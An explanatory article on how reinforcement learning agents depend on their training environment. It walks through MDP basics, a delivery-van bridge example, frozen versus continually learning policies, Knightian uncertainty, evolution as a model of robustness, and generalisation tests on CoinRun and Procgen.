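# How reinforcement learning depends on a known environment, and what happens outside it

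## What reinforcement learning is and what a change of environment does to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Nobody gives it the correct action in advance, unlike in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon, Go and racing games, to control robots, and to decide when a health app should send its user a reminder.

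The system usually does its trial and error in an environment that engineers supply, such as a game or a simulator, before anybody relies on it. It learns what works in that environment. If the environment where people later use it behaves differently, what it learned may work badly there, and the system may have no way to correct this.

### The parts of the problem

A delivery van's software might choose each morning between two routes to the same customer, one over an old plank bridge and the other by a longer road. The software is the *agent*, and everything that responds to its choices is the *environment*. The environment includes the landscape and also the van's engine and sensors, because the agent cannot change those at will.

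After each trip the environment returns a *reward*, a single number. Crossing the bridge successfully gives a reward of 10. If a plank gives way, the van has to turn back and the reward is 0. Taking the road always gives 8. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions based on what it has observed. "Always take the bridge" is a policy, and so is "take the bridge unless it rained last night". Each trip is an *episode*, a run from a starting state to an end. A *reset* then puts the van back at the depot and the planks back in place, so yesterday's accident doesn't affect today's trip.

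The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts, ⟨S, A, P, R⟩. S is the set of states, here "at the depot", "delivered" and "failed". A is the set of actions, "bridge" and "road". P gives the transition probabilities, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R gives the reward for each transition. In training the bridge holds 99 times in 100, so P(delivered | depot, bridge) = 0.99 and P(failed | depot, bridge) = 0.01, while the road leads to "delivered" with probability 1.

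"Markov" means that the present state and action must contain everything that bears on what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. A further condition, often left unstated, is that the dynamics are stationary, meaning that P is the same on the thousandth trip as on the first. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical problems that arise in practice, explicitly assumes that the dynamics of an MDP are stationary unless noted otherwise.

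An agent in an MDP aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite. With γ = 0.9, an endless series of rewards of 8 has a return of 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80. Gazi and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. The discounted return then equals the expected total reward before the process stops, over an effective horizon of 1 / (1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9.

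The *value* of a state under a policy is the return to expect from that state onwards, and the value of an action is the return to expect from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. For the van the sums are short, since a trip involves one decision and then ends. The bridge has a value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and the road a value of 8. (One-step problems of this sort go by the name of contextual bandits.) In longer problems an action also has consequences for later choices, and the best achievable value V of a state obeys the Bellman optimality equation:

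V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′

The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. In every state, an *optimal policy* chooses an action that achieves this value.

The equation contains both P and R, so its solution and the resulting policy are specific to one P and one R. Changing either may change which action is best, but it does not always do so. If the bridge holds with probability p, crossing is worth 10p, and the bridge remains the better route as long as p exceeds 0.8. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.85, the van's expected reward drops by 1.4 a trip, but the old policy remains optimal because 8.5 is still more than 8. If p falls to 0.5, crossing is worth only 5, and the same policy becomes a bad one. A learning agent usually has no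 direct access to P or R and estimates values from experience, but those estimates still depend on the P and R of training because the experience came from them.

### What it means to freeze a policy

Freezing a policy means no longer updating it once the system goes into use. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues against this practice, calls training a policy and then freezing it "train-then-fix" and traces the approach through the field's best-known successes. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned by playing against itself and stopped learning when it competed. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did the same. The controllers that later steered stratospheric balloons and shaped the plasma in experimental fusion reactors were also frozen when put into use.

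Behdin and colleagues attribute part of the habit to the MDP itself. In MDP theory, learning is a search for an optimal policy, so nothing is left to learn once the search ends. The habit also has practical appeal, because engineers can test a frozen policy before release and know that the policy in use is the one they tested.

Freezing an agent after training works well where little changes. GT Sophy, an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo, trained entirely in simulation and then raced without learning further. Gazi and colleagues attribute its success partly to the simulator, which allowed practice on a huge scale without real crashes, and partly to the stability of the task. Opponents differed from race to race, but the actions, the rewards and the physics of the cars stayed substantially the same. Behdin and colleagues want most deployed systems to keep learning,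 but they exempt cases such as checkers, where a program has solved the game and further learning could not improve the results.

A frozen policy follows a fixed rule, but its actions still depend on what it observes. If the van has a camera and some of the bridges in training had visibly rotten planks, the policy may take the road whenever it sees rot. It has trouble when the observations do not reveal a change, or when the change never occurred in training and the policy has no suitable response.

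### What can change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) complain that this broad term often hides which part of the problem has changed. They split each step of interaction into the mechanisms that produce it, and count a shift only where at least one of them has changed. The three mechanisms that matter most here are the observations, the dynamics and the rewards. The other two are the starting state and how the machinery carries out a chosen action. Other agents are a further source of change, which researchers usually study separately.

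A shift in *observations* changes what the agent receives from the world but not the world itself. A driver whose windscreen fogs up is still on the same street, in the same traffic, but sees it less clearly. A new camera or a different season's light can have a similar effect on a policy that works from camera images.

In a shift of *dynamics*, the MDP's transition function P changes, so the same action in the same state has a different effect. For example, pressing the brake pedal stops a car in a few metres on dry asphalt and in many more on ice. Wear slowly changes the dynamics of any machine.

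*Rewards* change when the same outcomes start being valued differently. If a courier's employer switches from paying by the parcel to paying for punctuality, R changes even though the streets are the same. Behdin and colleagues point out that these changes tend to come from people revising priorities, regulations or safety requirements, and that a designer cannot foresee all of them.

*Other agents* change the problem by changing their own behaviour. A commuter finds a quiet side street, other drivers find it too, and within a month it is as slow as the main road. An MDP models only one agent, so everyone else's behaviour is part of P, and to the commuter the effect looks like a shift in dynamics. The practical difference is that other agents may be responding to what the agent does. Behdin and colleagues describe a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes by repeatedly suggesting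 one kind of content. A simulator that copied last year's users, however carefully, would not capture that change.

The timing of a change matters as well as its kind. The environment may change between training and use, or while the system is running, in which case it is called *non-stationary*. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026), which deals with programs that classify an unending stream of data, distinguishes two kinds of drift, and the distinction carries over well to reinforcement learning. A "real" drift changes the correct output for the same input, so old answers become wrong. A "virtual" drift brings unfamiliar inputs but leaves the old answers correct. Adding a new district to the van's delivery round would be a virtual drift, and everything the agent knew about the bridge would still hold. If the bridge itself weakened, the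 drift would be real, and acting on the old knowledge would do harm.

Calling an algorithm "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless the shift is specified. Wibowo and colleagues tested three common learning algorithms in small grid mazes, changing one mechanism at a time, and compared the results with published benchmarks. No algorithm did best under every change. Toy mazes are weak evidence about which algorithm to prefer elsewhere, but the ranking varied even there, which is enough to undermine a general claim of robustness. None of the earlier studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in the observation mechanism.

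### The weakened bridge

Now suppose the van's agent trains while the bridge holds with probability 0.99, but is used after the timbers have decayed and the probability has fallen to 0.5. Nothing visible has changed, but crossing is now worth 5, while taking the road is still worth 8.

The frozen agent keeps taking the bridge forever. It receives an average of 3 less reward per trip than it would on the road, but it doesn't update its policy in response to the zeros it receives from repeated failures.

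An agent that goes on learning can do better, but how much better depends on a detail of its arithmetic. Most methods that estimate values use some form of one rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The number α is the *step size*, the fraction of the surprise that goes into the estimate. If α is 1/k at the k-th crossing, the estimate is the average of all the rewards so far. If α is constant, recent rewards count more than older ones. With α = 0.1, for example, the influence of each reward shrinks by a tenth at every later crossing.

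Suppose the averaging learner has already made 10,000 training crossings with an average of 9.9, for a total of 99,000. After n crossings of the weakened bridge, its expected estimate is (99,000 + 5n) / (10,000 + n), which falls below 8 only when 3n exceeds 19,000. That takes 6,334 crossings, for a total expected loss of about 19,000. The learner with a constant step size of 0.1 also starts at 9.9, but its expected estimate after n crossings is 5 + 4.9 × 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 8 after five crossings, for a total expected loss of 15.

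| Crossings of the weakened bridge | Expected estimate, averaging learner | Expected estimate, constant step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| 1 | 9.90 | 9.41 |
| 4 | 9.90 | 8.21 |
| 5 | 9.90 | 7.89: takes the road |
| 1,000 | 9.45 | – |
| 6,334 | just under 8: takes the road | – |

These are expected values, so a single van could do better or worse, but the gap is far too large for luck to close. The averaging learner adapts slowly because it gives crossings from before the change the same weight as recent ones, and the more it trained before the change, the more slowly it adapts.

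The fast learner's speed makes it prone to error when nothing has changed. In the old world, where the bridge holds 99 times in 100, three failed crossings in a row lower its estimate from 9.9 to 8.91, then 8.02, then 7.22, and it leaves a sound bridge for a road that yields 1.9 less reward. Three consecutive failures have a one in a million chance at any given point, but two failures, a success and another failure are also enough, bringing the estimate to 7.40. The averaging learner would need 2,376 failures in a row to make the same mistake. A learner with a step size of 0.01 falls between the two, taking 49 crossings to abandon the weakened bridge and 22 straight failures to abandon the sound one.

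No setting avoids this trade-off. Poole and Mackworth (2023) explain in the textbook section *13.3 Temporal Differences* that a guarantee that the estimate converges to the average is incompatible with the ability to adapt when the process behind the rewards changes. Cossu and colleagues discuss a broader version, the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which too much readiness to learn erases old knowledge and too little blocks new knowledge. A constant step size can also be useful when the world does not change. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, constructed a problem with fixed rules on which an algorithm that keeps adjusting can beat any algorithm that settles down, and found the same advantage in a program learning to play Go.

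Then somebody repairs the bridge. A learner that has switched to the road earns 8 per trip and gets no new information about the bridge, so its estimate of the bridge stays low. The frozen agent, which never stopped using the bridge, goes back to earning 9.9. If the bridge was weak for 100 trips, the frozen agent lost 300 in that time and the fast learner lost only 15, an advantage of 285. But the fast learner now earns 1.9 less per trip than the frozen agent, so after 150 trips that advantage is gone.

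The remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse to find out whether it still is. A van that tries the bridge on one trip in 20 loses an average of 0.15 in reward per trip while the bridge is weak. If its estimate for the bridge has fallen to 5 when the bridge is repaired, it needs about nine more crossings to raise the estimate above 8, which take about 180 trips at that rate.

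## What the mathematics of reinforcement learning fixes in advance

The agent could easily recover from the weakened bridge because only one probability had changed, the rewards reflected the change, and the better route was already one of its two actions. But if the town starts impounding every van that crosses the bridge, the agent has no state for an impounded van, only "at the depot", "delivered" and "failed". If a ferry opens that is faster than both routes, the agent has no action for boarding it, and exploration won't find one, because exploring means trying the actions already on the list.

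*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way reinforcement learning defines its problems excludes changes of this kind. The paper is an extended argument without experiments, and its central idea comes from economics.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable *risk* from unmeasurable *uncertainty*. A casino faces risk because it doesn't know where the roulette ball will land, but it knows every possible outcome and its probability, so it can work out what a year of roulette will earn. Someone who founds a company or moves to another city also faces many outcomes that nobody could have listed in advance. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody can assign probabilities because nobody knows all the possible outcomes. Lehman and colleagues illustrate it with an example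 from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, the invention of the wheel. Nobody could have given that event a probability beforehand, because anyone able to describe it would already have invented the wheel.

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) distinguishes Knightian uncertainty from two kinds of uncertainty that game-playing programs already handle. The first is randomness, such as that of dice and shuffled cards, which no amount of play removes. The second is not knowing how good each move is, which practice reduces. Knightian uncertainty would arise in a chess game if the rooks suddenly started moving like bishops, because the player would know neither the current rules nor which rules were possible.

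Some technical work uses Knight's term more narrowly. *Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025) treats it as a family of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. Such a family can represent uncertainty about how strong the bridge is, but it covers the ferry only if somebody thought to include it.

Lehman and colleagues define robustness to Knightian uncertainty as an agent's capacity to succeed in unforeseeable situations, or at least to fail gracefully.

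### The closed-world assumptions

The most basic assumption is that the system will be used in its training environment. Training maximises the expected return there, so two policies with the same return count as equally good, however differently they would behave elsewhere. Worse, training can remove precautions. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to fly on an ordinary day. If no simulated flight ever finds its airport closed, a policy that carries spare fuel scores lower than one that doesn't, and stronger optimisation will more reliably remove the reserve.

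The discount factor γ adds the assumption that the distant future hardly counts. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so losing a million at that distance matters as much as losing 43 now. A thousand steps is under 17 minutes for a robot that acts once a second and nearly three years for a shop that sets its prices once a day. A designer can raise γ to 0.999, which gives the same reward a weight of 0.37, but learning tends to slow down because returns that include more distant rewards vary more. Some algorithms drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step instead. As Lehman and colleagues note, the theory behind these algorithms often assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, which is a poor assumption about an unknown future.

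Episodes are assumed not to affect one another. A robot that finishes its task slightly faster by straining its motors gains a little in every episode, and the wear never shows up in training because each reset supplies fresh motors. If a breaking plank destroyed the van instead of turning it back, but a reset still followed every trip, the bridge would still be worth 9.9 and the road 8. But a firm with only one van would make 99 successful crossings on average before losing it, earning 990 in total. On the road, the van would pass that total on its 124th trip and keep earning.

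A designer who thinks of this can treat the van's whole working life as one episode that ends in a "wrecked" state. The better route then depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 the bridge still has the higher value, about 91 against 80 for the road, but with γ = 0.99 the road has the higher value, 800 against about 497.

Training data are usually undated. Many algorithms store past experience and learn from random batches of it, where a mistake from the first hour of training looks the same as one from the last. The averaging learner in the previous section had a similar weakness. A child can learn from touching a hot stove once, but Lehman and colleagues also worry that in training, rare disasters can disappear among thousands of uneventful examples.

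Finally, the expected reward is an average, and very different patterns of outcomes can have the same average. If two taxis take 40 minutes on average, but one varies by 5 minutes either way and the other by 20, anyone with a train to catch in 50 minutes should take the first. An agent rewarded only for time saved would value the two equally.

Expected reward also doesn't distinguish independent failures from failures that many copies share. Suppose 1,000 self-driving cars each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If their failures are independent, about ten cars fail per day. If they all run the same policy and it fails only in a rare kind of fog that occurs one day in 100, all 1,000 fail on that day and none fail on the others. The average number of failures and each car's expected reward are the same in both cases, but a city would find 1,000 failures in one day much harder to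 handle than ten a day.

Some of these assumptions are easier to give up than others. Researchers have lengthened the horizon, merged episodes, added dates to the data and penalised variance, each to fix a problem that somebody had noticed. The first assumption is harder to give up, because no setting adds a state or an action that nobody has thought of.

### An unfamiliar mushroom

A neural network produces an output for any input, including inputs unlike those in its training, but the training data may give no basis for that output. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their cap size and thickness. In training the two groups are well separated, and the network draws a boundary somewhere in the gap between them. If the agent then finds a new species whose measurements fall in that gap, the network classifies it as edible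 or deadly, even though nothing in the training data determined where in the gap the boundary should run. The sensible choice is to leave the mushroom alone, however closely it resembles edible ones.

In the mushroom example, an agent using ordinary decision theory can still be cautious if its probabilities are accurate. If a meal is worth 1 and death is worth −1,000, an agent that maximises expected reward should refuse any mushroom with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being deadly. The weak point is the network, which may give a confident probability where it has no evidence.

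Researchers have developed methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and these would help here, but they don't determine how to respond. For example, doing nothing is safe when an agent comes across an unfamiliar mushroom, but dangerous when it is in the fast lane of a motorway.

### What designers still have to specify

Reinforcement learning has many extensions for environments that are imperfectly known. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly all of them require the designer to specify in advance what may vary.

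In a *partially observable* MDP, the agent receives observations instead of the full state. It may not know whether the planks are rotten, but the designer has listed "rotten" and "sound" as the possibilities and fixed the rules that connect them to what the agent sees.

*Robust* reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best worst case over a set of possible environments. If the van's designer says that the bridge holds with a probability of at least 0.9, the worst case for crossing is 9 and the robust policy is to take the bridge. If the designer says at least 0.5, the worst case is 5 and the robust policy is to take the road. The guarantee holds for every environment in the set, but the choice of policy depends on the designer's guess about what the set should include. *Risk-sensitive* methods penalise variance or rare large losses, but they can only measure the variation that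 occurs in training. *Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, randomly changing features such as friction or lighting. The designer chooses which features to change and by how much.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback of planning for the worst case. The paper's agent assigns no probabilities to some possibilities, which it treats as Knightian, and picks the action whose worst case is best. In one experiment the agent chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, that machine also had a chance of losing 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared this agent with a Bayesian one, which started with a probability for each type of world and updated it with experience. They measured regret, the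 expected reward lost compared with the best policy for an agent that knew which world it was in.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Bayesian agent's initial belief | Median regret, Bayesian agent | Median regret, worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% risky | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% risky | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% risky | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The worst-case agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong belief, but no better than one with the right belief. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret. These are toy problems with no sequence of states. Aryal and colleagues also told the agent that there were two types of world and how large the loss from a disaster would be, so its uncertainty was limited to items on a list.

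*Meta-learning*, often described as learning to learn, trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one. This seems closer to what is missing, but it doesn't require the agent to be able to solve a new type of problem. Lehman and colleagues sketch how the best possible meta-learning agent behaves. It receives a task of a type it has practised many times, without being told which variant it is. It takes the actions that identify the variant most efficiently, then carries out a solution it learned in training.

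The van example shows how efficient that can be and how it can go wrong. Suppose the agent trains in many towns, half with bridges that hold 99 times in 100 and half with bridges that hold one time in two. In a new town, a single failed crossing raises the probability that the bridge is weak from 50% to 98%, and the road becomes the better choice for the next trip. The fast learner in the previous section needed five crossings on average to reach that point. But the agent also gets a reward of 0 if a parade has closed a sound bridge for the day. Its training towns had no closed bridges, so it settles on the closest explanation it learned, which is that the bridge is weak.

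Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) do let the list of states grow. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* presents what they describe as the first mathematical model of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning. When their agent reaches a state that isn't on the list, the algorithm adds it, sets its value to the average value of the known states, and then learns as usual. They prove that the total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

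This shows that mathematics can deal with some unlisted states, but the model keeps most of the closed-world assumptions. The actions are fixed, so the agent still can't take the ferry. Every episode returns the agent to a familiar starting state, so it survives every surprise. The proof also assumes that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. Zhu and colleagues call this the homeland condition, and guaranteeing it requires already knowing something important about the unknown states.

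### Objections

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. In a 1976 passage quoted by Lehman and colleagues, he proposed treating people as if they assigned a numerical probability to "every conceivable event". On this view, an agent that meets something unexpected had poor probabilities and only needs better ones.

A Bayesian agent needs a list of hypotheses before it can assign them probabilities. If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, more evidence can make the agent more confident in a false one. The designer could add a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of", and give it a probability of 1%. But to choose between the bridge and the road, the agent would also need the expected reward of each route if the catch-all were true, and there is no way to calculate that from the hypothesis.

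Friedman's view works better for broad classes of events. An airline can decide to carry spare fuel without foreseeing a volcanic eruption, because its records show how often flights run long for any reason. Spare fuel is evidence, as Lehman and colleagues argue, that some policies cope better than others with the unforeseen, but an airline could choose the same policy by estimating a probability from past delays. Knight's distinction matters most where no such records exist or where the future may not resemble them.

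Another reply is that reinforcement learning has no fixed core to criticise. If the MDP is too narrow, researchers can relax its assumptions, as they have done many times. In principle, they could include the whole world in the state, so that a change in the rules would be another transition and nothing would lie outside the model.

That saves the formalism only in theory. An agent can't store or compute with a model of a world that contains the agent itself and millions of others at least as complicated. Aryal and colleagues emphasise this difficulty, and *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) tries to build it into the mathematics by placing the agent inside its environment. In practice designers choose a small model, so the dispute is about which small models the field habitually chooses and whether those habits hide the problem.

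*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises three assumptions in the field. The first is that research should centre on environments, which have a standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), while agents have none. The second is that learning is a search that ends with a solution, which the paper would replace with adaptation that goes on indefinitely. The third is the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising a sum of single-number rewards can express any goal. This holds only if the goal satisfies five axioms, one of which requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, and that is difficult when some outcomes are as hard to compare as justice and happiness. Abel and colleagues would drop the first two assumptions and keep the reward hypothesis, with its limits stated openly.

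Even so, the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't require a closed world. Abel and colleagues quote the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, which describes an agent as always trying to increase its reward and doesn't require it ever to reach the maximum. Lehman and colleagues' account of what the usual problem statements encourage is therefore better supported than their suggestion that the formalism rules out an unknown future altogether.

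Foundation models, large neural networks trained on very broad data such as much of the text on the internet, pose the most serious challenge. Their training also assumes a closed world, yet they are often useful for the new problems people bring them every day. Lehman and colleagues accept that, with enough data, interpolating between known examples covers a surprising amount of language-based behaviour, but they also describe failures that remain. One of their examples is ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to need skills that are rare in the training data, which language models had failed at until shortly before the paper was written.

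OpenAI's model o3 solved most of the original ARC puzzles in December 2024, and scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, have since risen as well. This progress weakens the claim that training on broad data leaves a permanent gap of the kind ARC was meant to expose. It doesn't disprove the claim, because developers have known for years what an ARC puzzle looks like, so this type of puzzle is no longer an unknown unknown.

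The argument is hard to test for the same reason. If a model copes with something new, a critic can say that the training data must have covered it, and if it fails, the critic can count that as support. Samothrakis and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which an agent would train on variants of chess and then have to play poker or backgammon after five to ten demonstration games, with no model of the rules. The test would work properly only once, since developers would prepare for it the next time.

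### The comparison with evolution

Lehman and colleagues base much of their argument on biological evolution, which has no formal model of risk but has produced animals that cope with new surroundings. Zebra mussels, for example, travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and soon outcompeted the native species. In the usual engineering approach, which Lehman and colleagues call "anticipate-and-train", developers collect problems, imagine some more, train one policy on all of them and release it. In evolution's approach, which they call "diversify-and-filter", many lineages live in different ways at once, and those that can't cope die out, however long they have lasted. Each species' adaptations also create new situations for the others. Mutation can alter any part of an organism, including the way it learns, whereas a reinforcement learning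 algorithm usually stays as its programmers wrote it.

But zebra mussels were chosen as an example after they had spread. Any species that arrived in the same tanks and died would not have drawn attention by blocking water pipes. Lehman and colleagues also appeal to the Lindy effect, the idea that something that has lasted a long time is likely to last longer. If evolution's filter made lineages robust to new kinds of trouble, old lineages ought to survive crises better than young ones.

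In the fossil record of marine animals, lineages that have survived past crises are more likely to survive the next one, but this may be only because the more vulnerable lineages have already died out. Suppose half of 1,000 lineages have a 90% chance of surviving each crisis and the other half have a 50% chance. The group's overall survival rate is 70% in the first crisis. After three crises, about 85% of the remaining lineages are the hardier kind, and the group's survival rate has risen to 84%, although no lineage has changed. In the preprint *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) model this effect alone and argue that it accounts for the pattern in marine fossils.

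The pattern is also not universal. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that older insect lineages were more likely to die out in the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, but that age had no effect in the calmer periods before and after. *Origins of Biodiversity* reviews evidence on both sides, and Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, doubts that young species generally die out faster. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years and then disappeared.

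Survivorship bias limits what the comparison shows but doesn't refute it, since evolution works by filtering out the fragile. Species that survived past troubles may or may not be ready for a new one. The robustness also belongs mainly to life as a whole, which continues while individual species go extinct, whereas an engineer usually needs one particular system to survive.

Animal behaviour provides better evidence. Mice avoid open spaces and toads avoid large moving things, and both rules give some protection against predators that the species has never met. Evolution has therefore produced general forms of caution as well as lucky survivors, although nobody has measured how far this caution extends to truly new dangers. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree with the argument. In their account, optimisation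 handles known unknowns, and an open-ended search that favours whatever differs from earlier attempts handles unknown unknowns. They add that evolution can't fully explain what an agent is, because it presupposes things that already copy themselves with variations. Their case is also conceptual, so it extends the argument but doesn't test it.

Lehman and colleagues suggest a version for machines. They would train many different policies that all handle the ordinary task, then discard those that fail on unusual cases. A van company could keep one policy that prefers the bridge and another that prefers the road, so it would still have a working policy if the bridge failed. But in their proposal people or language models write the unusual cases, so they must still anticipate what could go wrong. Selecting policies by how they perform in the real world would avoid this, but it would cause real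 accidents.

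## Game agents tested on levels they had not seen

Video games are well suited to studying how a trained agent copes with something new, because a lost game harms nobody and a program can generate unlimited new levels. But researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to represent the policy, paid little attention to new levels at first. For years their standard benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, and they usually scored an agent on the same game it had trained on. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a paper on a 2020 competition, calls this a significant flaw, because an agent can do well on the Atari games without generalising in any meaningful way.

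A high score on a familiar game can come from a general skill, such as dodging whatever approaches, or from memorising what to press and when. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) showed how misleading such a score can be in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on games whose levels always came in the same order, roughly as in the Atari benchmark, and sent an agent back to the first level whenever it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. Presenting the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

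### CoinRun and Procgen

The remedy was *procedural generation*, where a program builds each level from a number called a seed. Different seeds give different levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and keep others for the test. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin.

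Eight agents trained on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth met a new level in almost every episode, about two million in all. Each agent practised for 256 million time steps. Its average score over 10,000 episodes was then measured, with no further learning, both on its training levels and on unseen ones. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call what such a test measures "zero-shot generalisation". The *generalisation gap* is the score on training levels minus the score on unseen levels.

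The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions, for a larger and a smaller network.

| Training levels | Larger network: training levels | Larger network: unseen levels | Gap | Smaller network: unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 | 66.79 | 32.66 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 | 70.54 | 27.31 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 | 78.35 | 11.83 |
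| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 | 87.58 | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 | 90.04 | 0.83 |

An agent that had learned to complete nearly all of its 100 training levels failed a third of new levels from the same generator. Training on more levels closed the gap between the success rates on training levels and new ones, and a larger network needed far fewer levels to close it. The gap alone can be misleading, though. With 16,000 training levels, the smaller network's gap was less than two percentage points, but it still failed one new level in eight.

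The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, 16,000 training levels still left a gap of 12 points, and it took 128,000 to close it.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried *regularisation*, techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Researchers had used them in supervised learning for years, but they seem pointless when the training and test levels are the same. With 500 CoinRun training levels, several of them narrowed the gap between training and test performance, including penalising large weights and covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles. Combining techniques helped only slightly more than using one. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of them.

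In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues extended the test to the 16 Procgen games. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost all of them, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen ones. Beyond a certain point, adding levels often raised the training score too, which rarely happens in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a large set contains easy levels where agents learn skills that help on the hard ones.

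Procgen became a standard test, usually with 200 or 500 training levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, still left significant gaps between performance on training levels and on unseen levels in all 16 games. Each of these agents learned one game from scratch, whereas language models have had much broader training before they play an unfamiliar game, so the level counts don't apply to them.

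### Not knowing which level it is

Researchers who use regularisation or larger training sets to close the gap are treating it as ordinary overfitting, which also occurs in supervised learning. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that reinforcement learning has a further problem, which comes from acting more than once in the same situation.

A hypothetical game has two doors, with an exit behind one of them. A painted sign shows which door is right, so the screen contains everything a player needs and the game is fully observed. A player who opens the wrong door loses one point and sees the same screen again, for up to 20 tries. The agent learns to read every sign in training, then reaches a new level with an unfamiliar sign. Based on the training signs, the new sign has a 90% chance of meaning "left" and a 10% chance of meaning "right".

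There are now two possible levels, and the agent can't tell which one it is in. The sign still settles the matter, but only for somebody who can read it. The average number of wrong doors depends on what the agent does with its uncertainty:

| Rule | Wrong doors if the exit is on the left | Wrong doors if the exit is on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Left or right with equal chance | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
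| Left with a chance of 75% | 0.33 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Left first, then right | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Always choosing the left door is the best policy in nine levels out of ten, but it does worse on average than choosing a door at random each time, because in the tenth level it opens the wrong door 20 times. Standard training tends to produce this policy. An MDP always has an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, and the screen after a wrong door is the same state as before. The best policy overall tries the other door after a failure, which requires the agent to remember the failure. Training does not reward remembering failures, because an agent that can read every sign never opens a wrong door.

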